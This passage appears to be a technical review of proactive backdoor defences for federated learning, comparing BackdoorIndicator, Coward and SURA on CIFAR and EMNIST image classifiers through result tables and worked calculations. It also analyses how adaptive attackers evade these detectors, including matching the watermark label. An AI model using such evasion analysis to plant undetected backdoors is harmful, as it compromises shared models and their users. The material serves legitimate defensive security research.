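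$$-\sum_c q_c \ln p_c$$

This is smallest when $p_c = q_c$, so the best guess is the class mix of the training data. In the earlier table, client B at α = 0.3 had 268 frogs and 97 planes among 500 images. A model that had fully adapted to client B's data would give every sufficiently strange image a probability of 53.6% for "frog" and 19.4% for "plane". Its confidence isn't high, but its top prediction is always "frog", so it gets every planting image labelled "frog" right. The two papers describe different behaviour far from the training data, and either can cause a false alarm.

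A real client trains for only a few passes from the global model, so its model's predictions shift only part of the way towards its own class mix. The output biases shift in the same direction. In the earlier example, one training step raised client B's frog bias by $0.436\eta$. If an OOD image activates few of the network's learned features, its scores depend mainly on these biases, so the "frog" score rises on all such images.

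These shifts shrink as the model learns to recognise the client's images. This may be why Li and Dai's average FPR fell from 28.8% for attacks starting at round 400 to 20.8% for those starting at round 1,200.

BackdoorIndicator doesn't compare clients' updates, so it avoids the main way in which differing data mislead passive detectors. But differing data can still cause false alarms if a client's class mix determines which classes its model assigns to out-of-distribution images. In that case, the false positive rate should rise as α falls and clients' data differ more. Li and colleagues' results support this on only one of three datasets.

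| Main task | FPR at α = 0.9 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.0% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.0% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| EMNIST | 57.8% | 52.7% | 45.6% |

In Li and Dai's tests on CIFAR-10, the FPR also rose as α fell. Averaged over the attacker's four learning rates, it was 13.5% at α = 0.9, 15.9% at 0.5 and 19.3% at 0.2. But differences of this size could have other causes. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the FPR rose from 23.0% to 34.7% when the attacker used a fainter trigger and a lower learning rate, although the honest clients apparently had equally uneven data in both tests.

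On EMNIST, the false positive rate (FPR) was highest when the data were most evenly distributed, so skewed data can't be the only cause of the bias. In that test, the server planted greyscale photographs that look nothing like handwritten characters. The models may have assigned these photographs to a few classes regardless of the client's data.

### From a favoured class to a rejected client

Suppose the main task has ten classes and the planting set has 1,000 images, 100 for each label. An honest client returns a model that classifies 960 of the images as frogs and spreads the other 40 evenly over the remaining nine classes. For each label, the model classifies about 96 of the 100 images as frogs, because the server chose the labels at random.

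| Assigned label | Images | Classified as frog | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 100 | 96 | 96 | 96% |
| Each of the other nine | 100 | 96 | 0.4 on average | 0.4% |
| All labels | 1,000 | 960 | 100 | 10% |

The overall accuracy is 10%, the same as random guessing, so nothing of the planted task is left. But the server uses the highest accuracy on any label, which is 96%. This is above the 95% threshold, so the server rejects the update and names "frog" as the attacker's target.

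If the server knew that the attacker's target was "plane", it could check that label alone and would accept this client. Because it doesn't know the target, a strong bias towards any of the ten classes causes a false alarm.

A higher threshold would help only in mild cases. At 97%, the server would accept this client, but a client whose model classifies every planting image as a frog scores 100% and fails at any threshold. Checking overall accuracy as well wouldn't help either, because a backdoored model that classifies every OOD image as its target class would also score 10% overall.

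### High accuracy without planting

Li and colleagues looked for this bias in a federated training run, again on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.3 and one attacker among 100 clients. The planting set was made up of EMNIST characters, with a tenth of them assigned to each label. They ran the test with and without the planting step.

Some honest clients approached or exceeded 95% accuracy on a label even when the server had planted nothing. When the server had planted a task, honest clients reached high accuracy on more classes. Incomplete forgetting can't explain the first result, because there was no planted task to forget.

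Li and colleagues show each client's data next to its predictions, but they don't report how often the favoured class was also the client's most common one. The link between the two is therefore still an inference from how networks extrapolate.

The malicious client's model assigned the OOD images to the attacker's target class even when the server had planted nothing. Li and Dai attribute BackdoorIndicator's detections to the coexistence effect. But if a backdoor makes a network assign unfamiliar images in general to the target class, the model can fail the test without any planted task to preserve. The test would then be detecting a strong OOD prediction bias, which an honest client's model can also have.

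Next, Li and colleagues followed individual clients over time. Without planting, the client they show kept favouring the same class across rounds, as expected if the bias came from its unchanging data. With planting, its favoured class changed frequently, so the server might flag such a client for a different backdoor each time.

Each client's bias was measured as the standard deviation, across classes, of the share of images its model assigned to each class. With ten classes, this is 0 if the model spreads the images evenly and 0.3 if it assigns them all to one class. Across all 100 clients, planting increased both the bias and its variation over time.

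Clients with more bias were wrongly flagged more often. This is partly true by construction, since a model that assigns almost all the planting images to one class must score highly on that label. The comparison with and without planting is better evidence, because it shows that the defence adds to the bias that causes its false alarms.

### Random labels for similar images

Li and colleagues think the favoured class probably keeps changing because BackdoorIndicator assigns labels at random. The server may label one handwritten seven "frog" and another, almost identical seven "truck".

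A simple calculation shows how this could make predictions unstable. Suppose the planting set has 100 sevens, of which 14 are labelled "frog", 13 "truck" and the rest something else. Suppose a client's training then erases the details the network used to tell sevens apart, but leaves an overall response to sevens. The network would then fit the labels best by giving every seven a 14% probability of "frog" and a 13% probability of "truck". The logits for these two classes differ by only $\ln(14/13) \approx 0.07$, so a push towards "truck" slightly larger than this would change all 100 predictions from "frog" to "truck".

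If the other digits are similarly close to a tie, a slight general preference for one class can move most of the planting set into that class. By comparison, the scores that match client B's own data differ by $\ln(268/97) \approx 1.02$ between "frog" and "plane", so changing the favoured class would take a push about 14 times as large. This fits the stable preference that Li and colleagues saw without planting.

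Li and colleagues call BackdoorIndicator's label mapping "random and dynamic", but Li and Dai's algorithm takes a labelled planting set as input, which suggests that the labels stay the same throughout. In either case, the near-ties could make the favoured class change, because the global model and the client's training path differ from round to round.

Neither paper tests the explanation directly, which would require changing only the labels. Li and colleagues found less bias with their own method, which gives all planting images of one kind the same label, but that method also differs from BackdoorIndicator in other ways.

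### Which images to plant

Both papers tested BackdoorIndicator with several planting sets on CIFAR-10. Li and Dai used 800 images at α = 0.2 and averaged five runs. Li and colleagues used 1,000 images, apparently at α = 0.9, and reported one figure per setting. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR, in per cent.

| Planting images | Li and Dai | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of 300,000 random images | 95.8 / 19.0 | not tested |
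| CIFAR-100 | 95.6 / 22.4 | 97.0 / 14.2 |
| EMNIST characters | 93.0 / 32.3 | 98.0 / 24.0 |
| Random noise | 90.0 / 41.3 | 100.0 / 57.4 |

In both papers, photographs of other subjects cause the fewest false alarms, characters cause more, and noise causes the most. The TPR changes much less. Noise probably causes the most false alarms because the network extracts similar features from different noise images, so it tends to assign them to the same class. Photographs of apples, chairs and tractors have more varied features and should spread over more classes.

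When the planting images are random noise, the server wrongly rejects at least two in five honest updates. Li and Dai conclude that there are no strict requirements on the source of the images and that even noise is enough, but this is true only of the TPR.

Similarity to the main task is not a reliable guide to choosing a planting set for BackdoorIndicator. Li and colleagues write that the method does worse as the planting images diverge from the main task, and noise was the worst choice on all three datasets, with an FPR of 60.0% on CIFAR-100 and 73.5% on EMNIST. But when the main task was CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 photographs gave a higher FPR (44.6%) than EMNIST characters (34.0%), even though the photographs are much more like the clients' images.

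A server also can't easily find out which set is best for its own task, because measuring the FPR requires knowing which clients are honest.

### How many images to plant

Li and Dai also varied the number of planting images on CIFAR-10, again averaging five runs.

| Images | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.6% | 53.2% |
| 200 | 88.6% | 23.5% |
| 500 | 93.2% | 23.7% |
| 800 | 95.6% | 22.4% |
| 1,100 | 96.2% | 19.3% |

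Chance probably accounts for much of the FPR with 100 images. Each label then has about ten images, and the model has to get all ten right to reach 95%. Suppose an honest client's model has a 70% chance of getting each planting image right, independently of the others. It has a 2.8% chance of getting all ten right for a given label, and a 25% chance of doing so for at least one of the ten labels. With 20 images per label, where one mistake is allowed, the chance of reaching 95% on at least one label falls to 7%. With 80 images per label, it is practically zero.

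Using more images removes the error due to chance but not OOD prediction bias. If a model assigns 96% of the images to one class, a larger planting set only makes the estimate of that 96% more precise. The FPR therefore stays near 20% from 200 images onwards, whereas it would keep falling towards zero if chance were the only problem.

Li and Dai report an FPR of only 16% to 22% on CIFAR-100, although the same calculation suggests that the danger is greater there, because each label has only about eight images and a model has a hundred chances to do well on a label. The FPR may be lower than expected because the planted task fades faster when there are more classes.

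### How long to plant

The planted task has to survive a malicious client's training, at least for images with the attacker's label. Training on the planting set for longer should make the task more durable and a malicious model easier to detect. But longer training also moves the global model further from what it has learned about the main task. If planting increases OOD prediction bias, it should also cause more false alarms.

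When Li and Dai increased the planting length on CIFAR-10 from 10 training steps to the default of 200, the TPR rose only from 95.0% to 95.6%, but the FPR rose from 16.0% to 22.4%. The standard deviations of the FPR over five runs were 2.8 and 3.6 percentage points, so the difference is probably real. With ten clients in each round, nine of them honest, the shorter planting would wrongly flag about one fewer honest update every two rounds. Li and Dai don't discuss the lower FPR.

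Their tests of the penalty for changing the global model give less clear evidence. A stronger penalty should also make the planting gentler, but the false positive rate showed no steady trend as the penalty increased.

The obvious next test would use zero steps. Li and colleagues' run without planting suggests that the server might still catch the attacker while flagging fewer honest clients. They don't report a TPR or FPR for that run, so it is unclear how much planting a task improves BackdoorIndicator.

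A server could instead try to train the bias away. Hein and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images and to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images. Its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes. Its confidence on CIFAR-100 images hardly changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%, so the server would have to train on the planting images themselves. That would conflict with BackdoorIndicator's planted task, which requires the model to give each of those images a definite label.

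## Does reversing the test remove the false alarms?

In Coward, Li and colleagues reverse BackdoorIndicator's test by rejecting clients whose models do badly on a watermark, a backdoor planted by the server. The watermark's label will usually differ from the attacker's, so training on the attacker's backdoor should destroy the watermark, while honest training should leave enough of it for the client to pass. In their tests with varying data skew, BackdoorIndicator rejected 23% to 58% of honest updates and Coward rejected 1.6% to 9.6%. Coward's false alarms still increase as the data become more skewed, and the tests leave out the case in which the attacker's label matches the server's.

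### Two backdoors with different target labels

BackdoorIndicator relies on the coexistence effect, in which a later backdoor helps an earlier one with the same target label to survive. To test what happens when the labels differ, Li and colleagues trained a single ResNet model on CIFAR-10 and planted a backdoor targeting class 1 ("car"), triggered by WaNet, a slight warping of the whole image. They then planted a second backdoor targeting class 0 ("plane"), triggered by a pixel pattern. Like Li and Dai, they switched the running values in batch normalisation to match.

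The first backdoor's success rate fell steadily as the model learned the second, but fell much less when the model continued training on clean images instead. Li and colleagues call this the collision effect.

They explain both effects by saying that the network processes all triggered images as unfamiliar, so a later backdoor changes the label it gives to unfamiliar images in general. This reinforces an earlier backdoor with the same label and overwrites one with a different label.

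The earlier formula for the output layer, extended to every class, shows both effects. One training step on an image $x$ with label $c$ changes the score of class $k$ on another image $x'$ by

$$\eta\,(\mathbb{1}[k=c]-p_k)\; h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=c]$ is 1 for the label's own class and 0 for the others, $p_k$ is the model's probability for $k$ on $x$, and $h$ is again the input to the output layer. Suppose the server's watermark has the label "ship", a watermarked image gives $h = (0, 3)$ and an image with the attacker's trigger gives $(0, 4)$, so their product is 12. Because of the watermark, the model gives the attacker's image a probability of 0.6 for "ship" and 0.1 for "plane".

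| Attacker's target | Change in "ship" score on the watermarked image | Change in "plane" score |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | −7.2η | +10.8η |
| Ship | +4.8η | −1.2η |

Each training step on a triggered image pushes the watermarked image away from its label if the target is "plane", but strengthens the watermark if the target is "ship".

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label either, because the first backdoor's trigger also differed from the one that Li and Dai used. A cleaner test would keep both triggers and change only the second label.

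Li and colleagues have good evidence that an attack destroys the watermark. In their test with the same ten clients in every round, the attacker trained honestly for the first 20 rounds. When it started planting a backdoor in round 21, its accuracy on the watermark dropped sharply to almost zero. The test compares the same client before and after the attack began, so its data can't explain the drop.

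### Planting the watermark

The server uses two sets of images. For a CIFAR-10 task, the planting set has 1,000 EMNIST characters. The server pairs each kind of character with one class of the main task, so that every 0 is labelled "plane", every 1 is labelled "car", and so on. Li and colleagues call this the base mapping. The pairing is arbitrary, but unlike in BackdoorIndicator, all characters of one kind get the same label. Three other pairings gave false positive rates between 2.6% and 3.0%, compared with 2.4% for the default.

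For the second set, the server copies a fifth of these images, adds a WaNet trigger to the copies and labels them all "ship". This plants an ordinary backdoor, with the base mapping serving as the clean task. As in BackdoorIndicator, the server swaps the running values in batch normalisation before the broadcast and again before the test. Each round has four steps.

1. The server trains the global model $w_t$ on both sets for five iterations, minimising

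$$L(w) = L_{\text{base}}(w) + L_{\text{wm}}(w) + \lambda \lVert w - w_t \rVert_2$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the cross-entropy error on the planting set and $L_{\text{wm}}$ the error on the watermarked copies. The third term limits changes to the model, as in BackdoorIndicator.

2. It broadcasts the model, and the clients train it as usual.
3. In each returned model, the server measures the share of watermarked images that the model classifies as "ship". This share is the client's watermark accuracy.
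4. It rejects clients whose watermark accuracy is below 5% and averages the remaining updates, weighted by dataset size.

With 200 watermarked images, a client needs to get only ten right to pass. Like BackdoorIndicator, Coward tests each client separately and doesn't have to reject a set number of them. It plants the watermark with much lighter training, using five iterations at a learning rate of 0.001. In Li and colleagues' test, one iteration was enough to catch every malicious update.

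Longer planting raised BackdoorIndicator's false positive rate. In Coward, increasing planting from one iteration to five lowered the rate from 11.6% to 3.3%, because an honest client passes Coward's test by retaining some of the planted task instead of forgetting it.

### A biased client under the reversed test

Because of out-of-distribution (OOD) prediction bias, BackdoorIndicator rejected an honest client whose model classified 96% of the planting images as frogs. Suppose three honest clients return models that assign 96% of the images without a trigger to one class. The figures below are invented.

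| Favoured class | Effect of the trigger | Watermarked images classified as "ship" | Watermark accuracy | Coward's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Makes no difference | 192 of 200 | 96% | Accept |
| Frog | Still sends most images to "ship" | 120 of 200 | 60% | Accept |
| Frog | Makes no difference | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | Reject |

BackdoorIndicator would reject all three clients, because each model scores about 96% on one label. Coward accepts the first because high accuracy now counts in the client's favour, but this works only if the model favours the watermark label, which would happen by chance for only about one biased client in ten. The second client passes because its model still links the trigger to "ship", although it has lost the base mapping. The third client's bias causes a false alarm under the new test as well.

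Coward's accuracy on biased clients therefore depends mainly on how often the trigger survives. Li and colleagues give three examples of biased honest clients that the method accepted. One model leaned mildly towards class 9 and another sent the unmarked images to two dominant classes, but both still classified most watermarked images as class 8, the watermark label. The third collapsed to a single class, which happened to be class 8. None of the examples shows a collapse to another class.

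The low threshold also helps prevent false alarms. A model that has completely forgotten the watermark and spreads its predictions evenly over ten classes classifies about 20 of the 200 watermarked images as "ship" and passes. On CIFAR-10, Coward therefore rejects only models that avoid the watermark label. With a hundred classes, the same model would assign the watermark label to about two images and fail. Coward's FPR on CIFAR-100 was still 2.9% at α = 0.9, so honest clients there must have retained part of the watermark.

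Li and colleagues also measured OOD prediction bias across all clients and found that it was lower with Coward than with BackdoorIndicator or when the server planted nothing. Some reduction is expected because the base mapping trains the network to spread unfamiliar images over all the classes. Coward also raised fewer false alarms than BackdoorIndicator among clients with similar amounts of bias, so reducing the bias is not its only advantage.

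### The two proactive methods in the same tests

In the following results, the trigger is a fixed spot and the attacker trained at the honest clients' learning rate. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR, in per cent.

| Dataset | α | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 97.5 / 23.0 | 99.0 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 94.0 / 26.1 | 99.0 / 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 93.0 / 31.0 | 99.0 / 9.6 |
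| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 95.0 / 47.0 | 98.0 / 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 81.0 / 47.8 | 100.0 / 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 76.0 / 43.6 | 98.0 / 8.6 |
| EMNIST | 0.9 | 99.0 / 57.8 | 98.0 / 1.6 |
| EMNIST | 0.6 | 96.0 / 52.7 | 98.0 / 1.6 |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 96.0 / 45.6 | 98.0 / 8.3 |

At α = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator wrongly rejected an average of 2.8 of the nine honest clients per round, compared with 0.9 for Coward. Coward also kept the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 at about 1% at every α, while under BackdoorIndicator the rate reached 56.1% at α = 0.6 and 46.8% at 0.3. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower with Coward than with BackdoorIndicator, by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

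The choice of planting set accounts for some of the gap. Li and colleagues used EMNIST characters for both methods on the two CIFAR tasks, but BackdoorIndicator raises fewer false alarms on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images, which its designers chose. With those images, its FPR was 14.2% and Coward's was 6.7%, so it raised about twice as many false alarms as Coward rather than three or more times as many.

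Coward depends much less on the planting images than BackdoorIndicator does. Across three planting sets for each of the three main tasks, its FPR ranged from 1.5% to 12.7%, while BackdoorIndicator's ranged from 14.2% to 73.5%. Coward's FPR was highest with random noise on CIFAR-10, but still far below BackdoorIndicator's. Noise has no natural classes to pair with those of the main task, so unless Li and colleagues created artificial ones, the base mapping can't have contributed much there. The lower FPR would then likely come from the trigger and the reversed test.

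They also tested a stealthier attacker that used a faint blended trigger and half the learning rate. Each cell in the table below gives the TPR, FPR and attack success rate for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 93.0 / 34.7 / 4.9 | 100.0 / 3.3 / 4.8 |
| PGD | 92.0 / 34.1 / 5.5 | 97.5 / 4.2 / 5.9 |
| Neurotoxin | 52.5 / 31.7 / 79.1 | 99.5 / 7.8 / 4.1 |
| Chameleon | 87.0 / 33.8 / 8.4 | 94.5 / 9.1 / 26.1 |

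Coward's largest gain was against Neurotoxin, which BackdoorIndicator often missed. On CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, Coward caught at least 98.2% of malicious updates from all four attacks and rejected at most 9.4% of honest ones.

### Fewer missed updates but a stronger backdoor

Chameleon is the exception in the table. Coward caught more of its updates than BackdoorIndicator did, but the attack succeeded three times as often against Coward. If the attacker took part in all 200 rounds, Coward accepted about 11 malicious updates and BackdoorIndicator about 26.

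On EMNIST, Coward missed only 0.5% of Chameleon's updates, but the attack still succeeded 15.4% of the time. The other three attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. Chameleon's backdoors are designed to persist, so a few accepted updates may be enough for the attack to succeed.

This doesn't explain why BackdoorIndicator did better on CIFAR-10 after accepting more updates. One possible reason is that its heavier planting also weakens the backdoors it fails to detect. *TrojanDam* (2025) relies on this kind of suppression alone and doesn't try to identify attackers. Before each broadcast, the server plants OOD mappings that activate redundant neurons, which the main task hardly uses. It calculates the changes to the model from a mixture of the mapped images and a second OOD set that stands in for the main task's data. It then applies them only to the parts of the network that most influence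 those neurons.

If planting alone suppresses backdoors, Coward's light planting disturbs the model less but also gives less protection. Li and colleagues don't test this. They report only one figure per setting, so chance may also have contributed to the Chameleon result.

### False alarms that remain

Coward's false alarms become more common as α falls and client data become more skewed. On all three datasets, its FPR was 5.7 to 6.7 percentage points higher at α = 0.3 than at α = 0.9. Coward has fewer false alarms than BackdoorIndicator, but its false alarms increase more consistently with data skew.

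Some of this variation is chance. Li and colleagues ran Coward several times on CIFAR-10, apparently with the same default settings, and its FPR ranged from 2.4% to 7.3%. The increase on CIFAR-10 alone would be weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain similar increases on all three datasets.

Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms to honest clients with very skewed data, whose training erases more of the watermark. Clients that lack the watermark class should be the most likely to fail, because their training lowers that class's output bias. For example, client A in the earlier table for α = 0.3 had no ship images. If the model gives "ship" an average probability of 10% on client A's images, one training step lowers the "ship" bias by 0.1η, which lowers the score for "ship" on every input, including the watermarked characters.

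Such clients become more common as α falls. With ten classes, about 10% of clients have less than 1% of their images in a given class at α = 0.9, and about 36% do at α = 0.3. This explanation is an inference, because Li and colleagues don't report whether the rejected clients lacked ship images, though their experimental data would show it.

A lower threshold reduces the FPR but doesn't remove it. These results are for CIFAR-10 in the default setting.

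| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 100.0% | 8.6% |
| 15% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 100.0% | 13.9% |

The difference between the second and last rows implies that about 11% of honest updates had a watermark accuracy between 5% and 20%. Malicious updates were almost all below 1%. A server could therefore set the threshold anywhere in a fairly wide range without missing many attackers, at least when the data are only mildly uneven. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 5% on all three datasets, while BackdoorIndicator needed a different one for CIFAR-100.

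The watermark label matters more. Li and colleagues kept the attacker's target at class 0 and tried nine labels, again at α = 0.9.

| Watermark label | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (car) | 100.0% | 9.2% |
| 2 (bird) | 100.0% | 6.5% |
| 3 (cat) | 100.0% | 10.4% |
| 4 (deer) | 100.0% | 5.1% |
| 5 (dog) | 100.0% | 10.1% |
| 6 (frog) | 100.0% | 5.6% |
| 7 (horse) | 100.0% | 13.6% |
| 8 (ship) | 98.5% | 4.0% |
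| 9 (truck) | 100.0% | 17.8% |

Coward's default label, "ship", has the lowest FPR of the nine. The average is 9.1%, so the main results would probably have looked less favourable with a label chosen at random. Coward rejected more honest updates with "truck" on mildly uneven data than with "ship" at α = 0.3. A server has no easy way to find the best label in advance, and the same is true of BackdoorIndicator's planting images.

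The size of the planting set matters only when the set is small. With 200 images, and therefore 40 watermarked copies, Coward rejected 23.7% of honest updates. With 500 to 2,000 images, it rejected between 2.2% and 4.2%.

### When the attacker's label matches the server's

Li and colleagues say the label study covers all possible values, but their results leave out class 0, the attacker's target. That is the one label on which Coward would be expected to fail, given the coexistence effect. The attacker's training would strengthen the watermark, so its accuracy would be high and the server would accept the update.

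Their own case study supports this prediction. The malicious client's model classified the images as class 0 both with and without the trigger. Because the watermark label was "ship", watermark accuracy was near zero, which exposed the attacker. If the watermark label had been class 0, the same predictions would have given an accuracy near 100%. This is an inference, because the watermark would also have been different during training and neither paper reports the test.

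If the server picks its label at random and keeps it throughout training, an attacker's fixed target would match it one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in a hundred on CIFAR-100. In those cases the server might miss every malicious update. A TPR averaged over many labels would hide this problem, because 90% could mean either that the server misses a tenth of every attacker's updates or that it misses all the updates of one attacker in ten.

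The problem may already be visible in the tests with several attackers on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the TPR, FPR and attack success rate.

| Attack | Malicious | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70% | 99.4 / 44.6 / 40.5 | 100.0 / 11.2 / 10.5 |
| DBA | 70% | 98.8 / 15.8 / 11.9 | 100.0 / 11.2 / 10.3 |
| NBA | 30% | 97.8 / 39.4 / 11.0 | 98.7 / 7.1 / 10.1 |
| NBA | 50% | 93.7 / 38.2 / 32.6 | 98.5 / 15.0 / 10.1 |
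| NBA | 70% | 81.3 / 14.0 / 66.7 | 86.2 / 14.6 / 24.7 |

Li and colleagues write that Coward's TPR stayed above 99% in these tests, but it was below that in all three tests with uncoordinated attackers (NBA). When the attackers all targeted class 0, Coward caught every malicious update, even with 70% of clients malicious. When they had different targets, it caught 86.2%.

A matching label would explain this drop. If one of seven attackers had "ship" as its target and always passed, while the server caught the other six, the TPR would be 6/7, or 85.7%. If that attacker's backdoor worked every time and the other six stayed at the 10% of a clean model, the average success rate would be 23%, close to the reported 24.7%. Li and colleagues say only that these attackers use distinct backdoors, so the similarity in the figures could be a coincidence. BackdoorIndicator's TPR also fell in this test,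 and it has no single watermark label to match, so at least part of the drop could have another cause. Reporting each attacker's TPR separately would show whether a matching label caused the drop.

If the label changed every round, an attacker with a fixed target would match it in about 20 of 200 rounds, instead of in all or none. But BackdoorIndicator's results suggest that 20 accepted updates can be enough for a partly working backdoor. Remnants of earlier watermarks might also interfere with the new one. Li and colleagues mention changing labels as future work but don't test it.

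They also suggest checking the base mapping together with the watermark. An attacker with "ship" as its target would classify nearly all the unmarked characters as "ship" and lose the base mapping, so the server could reject it. But an honest client whose model favours "ship" would fail the same check. Coward currently accepts both clients, and adding this check would catch the attacker but bring back some of the false alarms that reversing the test removed.

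### Other defences since Coward

Researchers have continued to develop proactive defences since Li and colleagues posted Coward in August 2025. *Active defense framework against Byzantine attacks in federated learning* (Ren, Chen and Qu, 2026) describes a server that sends "test models" to the clients and weights each client by its response. Ren and colleagues tested this defence against attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors. Honest updates received at least 94% of the total weight in four of the five attacks, but only about 66% in the fifth, ALIE, which hides a small shift within the normal spread of updates. A stealthy backdoor also relies on a small shift, so the method may not work well against one.

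Their results also cast doubt on RECESS, the earlier method that sends each client a test gradient. On unevenly divided CIFAR images under an attack with false labels, the model's accuracy was 30.0% with RECESS, 56.8% with plain averaging and 63.6% with the new test models. RECESS also did worse than plain averaging when the data were i.i.d. (41.7% against 60.5%), so uneven data can't be the only reason for its low accuracy.

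Xu, Chen and Yang (2026), in *FedCPP*, combine proactive and passive defences against backdoors, as the opposite weaknesses of BackdoorIndicator and FLAME would suggest.

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents SURA, a method that falls between passive and proactive detection. In each round, SURA alters the returned models instead of the global model. It needs ten clean, labelled images from the main task, which the stricter threat model doesn't allow.

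1. For each client, the server adds nine-tenths of the client's update and one-tenth of the average update to the global model.
2. It trains this model for 12 steps on the ten images in the direction that increases its error, so that the model unlearns them.
3. It restores the global model's running means and variances and measures how much the error has increased.
4. It standardises the increases across clients, using the median and the median distance from it, and rejects clients whose increase is unusually large.

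The third step deals with the same problem as swapping the running values in BackdoorIndicator and Coward. At matched false positive rates, the attack success rate was 29.0% when the server skipped this step and 0.8% when it restored the values.

On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, with four malicious clients among 20, SURA caught 95.2% of malicious updates and rejected 1.65% of honest ones, averaged over six attacks. This FPR is lower than Coward's at α = 0.3, even though client data differed more. But all 20 clients took part in every round, and Kim and colleagues set the rejection threshold from separate training runs without attackers. A server with only ten images would struggle to simulate such runs. When Kim and colleagues used the same settings on CIFAR-10, with a different network and α = 0.5, the attacks succeeded 26.1% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% on CIFAR-100. They did not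 compare SURA with BackdoorIndicator or Coward.

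## What limits remain when the attacker knows the defence?

In the main tests of BackdoorIndicator and Coward, the attackers did not adapt their training to the defence. An attacker who knows that the server plants a task can try to pass the server's test while still planting a backdoor. Each team tested its own method against one such adaptive attacker, and the server accepted 47% of malicious updates under BackdoorIndicator and 37.5% under Coward.

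### The two adaptive tests

BackdoorIndicator rejects models that still perform the planted task well, so Li and Dai tested an attacker who weakened that task before returning the model. Coward rejects models that have lost the watermark, so Li and colleagues tested an attacker who guessed the watermark's label and tried to preserve it. The results are percentages, and those for BackdoorIndicator are means and standard deviations over three runs.

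| Defence | Attacker | TPR | FPR | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIndicator | Weakens the planted task | 53.0 ± 9.6 | 19.3 ± 4.2 | 39.1 ± 15.1 |
| BackdoorIndicator with norm clipping | Weakens the planted task | 75.3 ± 8.0 | 13.6 ± 8.2 | 9.9 ± 1.8 |
| Coward | Ignores the watermark | 100.0 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Coward | Changes its guess every five rounds | 99.5 | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| Coward | Changes its guess every round | 62.5 | 5.4 | 22.9 |

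BackdoorIndicator's true positive rate was about 96% in Li and Dai's repeated tests with attackers who ignored the planted task, so the adaptive attacker nearly halved it. The 39.1% attack success rate is only a rough estimate because the rate varied so much between the three runs.

Norm clipping helps because an attacker has to move the model a long way to weaken the planted task. The server shrinks every long update before testing it, which brings the model back towards the one it broadcast and restores part of the task. This should also restore part of the task in honest clients' models and cause more false alarms, but the FPR did not rise. Li and Dai don't report how well clipping alone worked against this attacker, so the lower attack success rate may come as much from the shorter updates as from better detection. They also didn't test an attacker who takes the clipping into account.

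Clipping would probably also work against Coward. It would restore part of the watermark in a malicious model too, and Coward accepts clients whose models retain the watermark.

An attacker can do damage without knowing about BackdoorIndicator. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary Neurotoxin attack with a faint trigger succeeded twice as often as Li and Dai's adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence.

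### Why guessing the label hurts the attacker's own backdoor

To preserve the watermark, the attacker must train its model to link some unfamiliar images to the guessed label, while its own backdoor links other unfamiliar images to a different label. Backdoors with different labels suppress each other, and this collision effect then occurs inside the attacker's model. Li and colleagues call this the "local collision contradiction".

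In the attacker's own model, before any averaging, the backdoor worked less often when the attacker changed its guess at the watermark more frequently. It worked 98.9% of the time when the attacker ignored the watermark, 90.4% when the attacker changed its guess every five rounds and 73.9% when it did so every round. In the global model, the attack that changed its guess every round succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 91.2% with no defence.

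The attack scored 13 percentage points above the roughly 10% that a clean model would score on this measure, which means that the trigger worked on about one in seven images from other classes. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack failed, but this success rate could matter in a medical or security application.

Correct guesses don't explain the drop in TPR, although Li and colleagues attribute it to them. With ten possible labels, a random guess is right about a tenth of the time, however often the attacker changes it. If the attacker took part in all 200 rounds, it guessed correctly in about 20. Yet the server accepted about 75 of its updates when the guess changed every round and only one when it changed every five rounds. Most of the 75 must have come from rounds with a wrong guess. Perhaps the weaker backdoor also damaged the watermark less, which could be enough to pass because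 a client's model needs to classify only 5% of the watermarked images correctly.

The contradiction also arises only if the attacker's target label differs from the watermark label. The adaptive test doesn't cover the case where they are the same.

### Few tests by outsiders

Both adaptive tests come from the teams that designed the defences, and each team tried only one strategy. Designers have little reason to look for the attack that breaks their own method, and someone else might find a stronger one. No independent adaptive test of either method appears to have been published. Li and colleagues, a rival team, tested BackdoorIndicator, but their attackers did not adapt to it.

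The benchmark *BackFed* lists BackdoorIndicator in its survey of defences, but it assumes that the attacker doesn't know the server's aggregation algorithm, so its tests can't show what an informed attacker would achieve. The benchmark also shows why independent tests are useful. *BackFed* reports that the published code for 3DFed miscalculated cluster distances when running DeepSight, which made DeepSight much worse at detecting the attack. *BackFed* also corrected an error in how another attack, A3FL, limited pixel values, which made A3FL much less effective.

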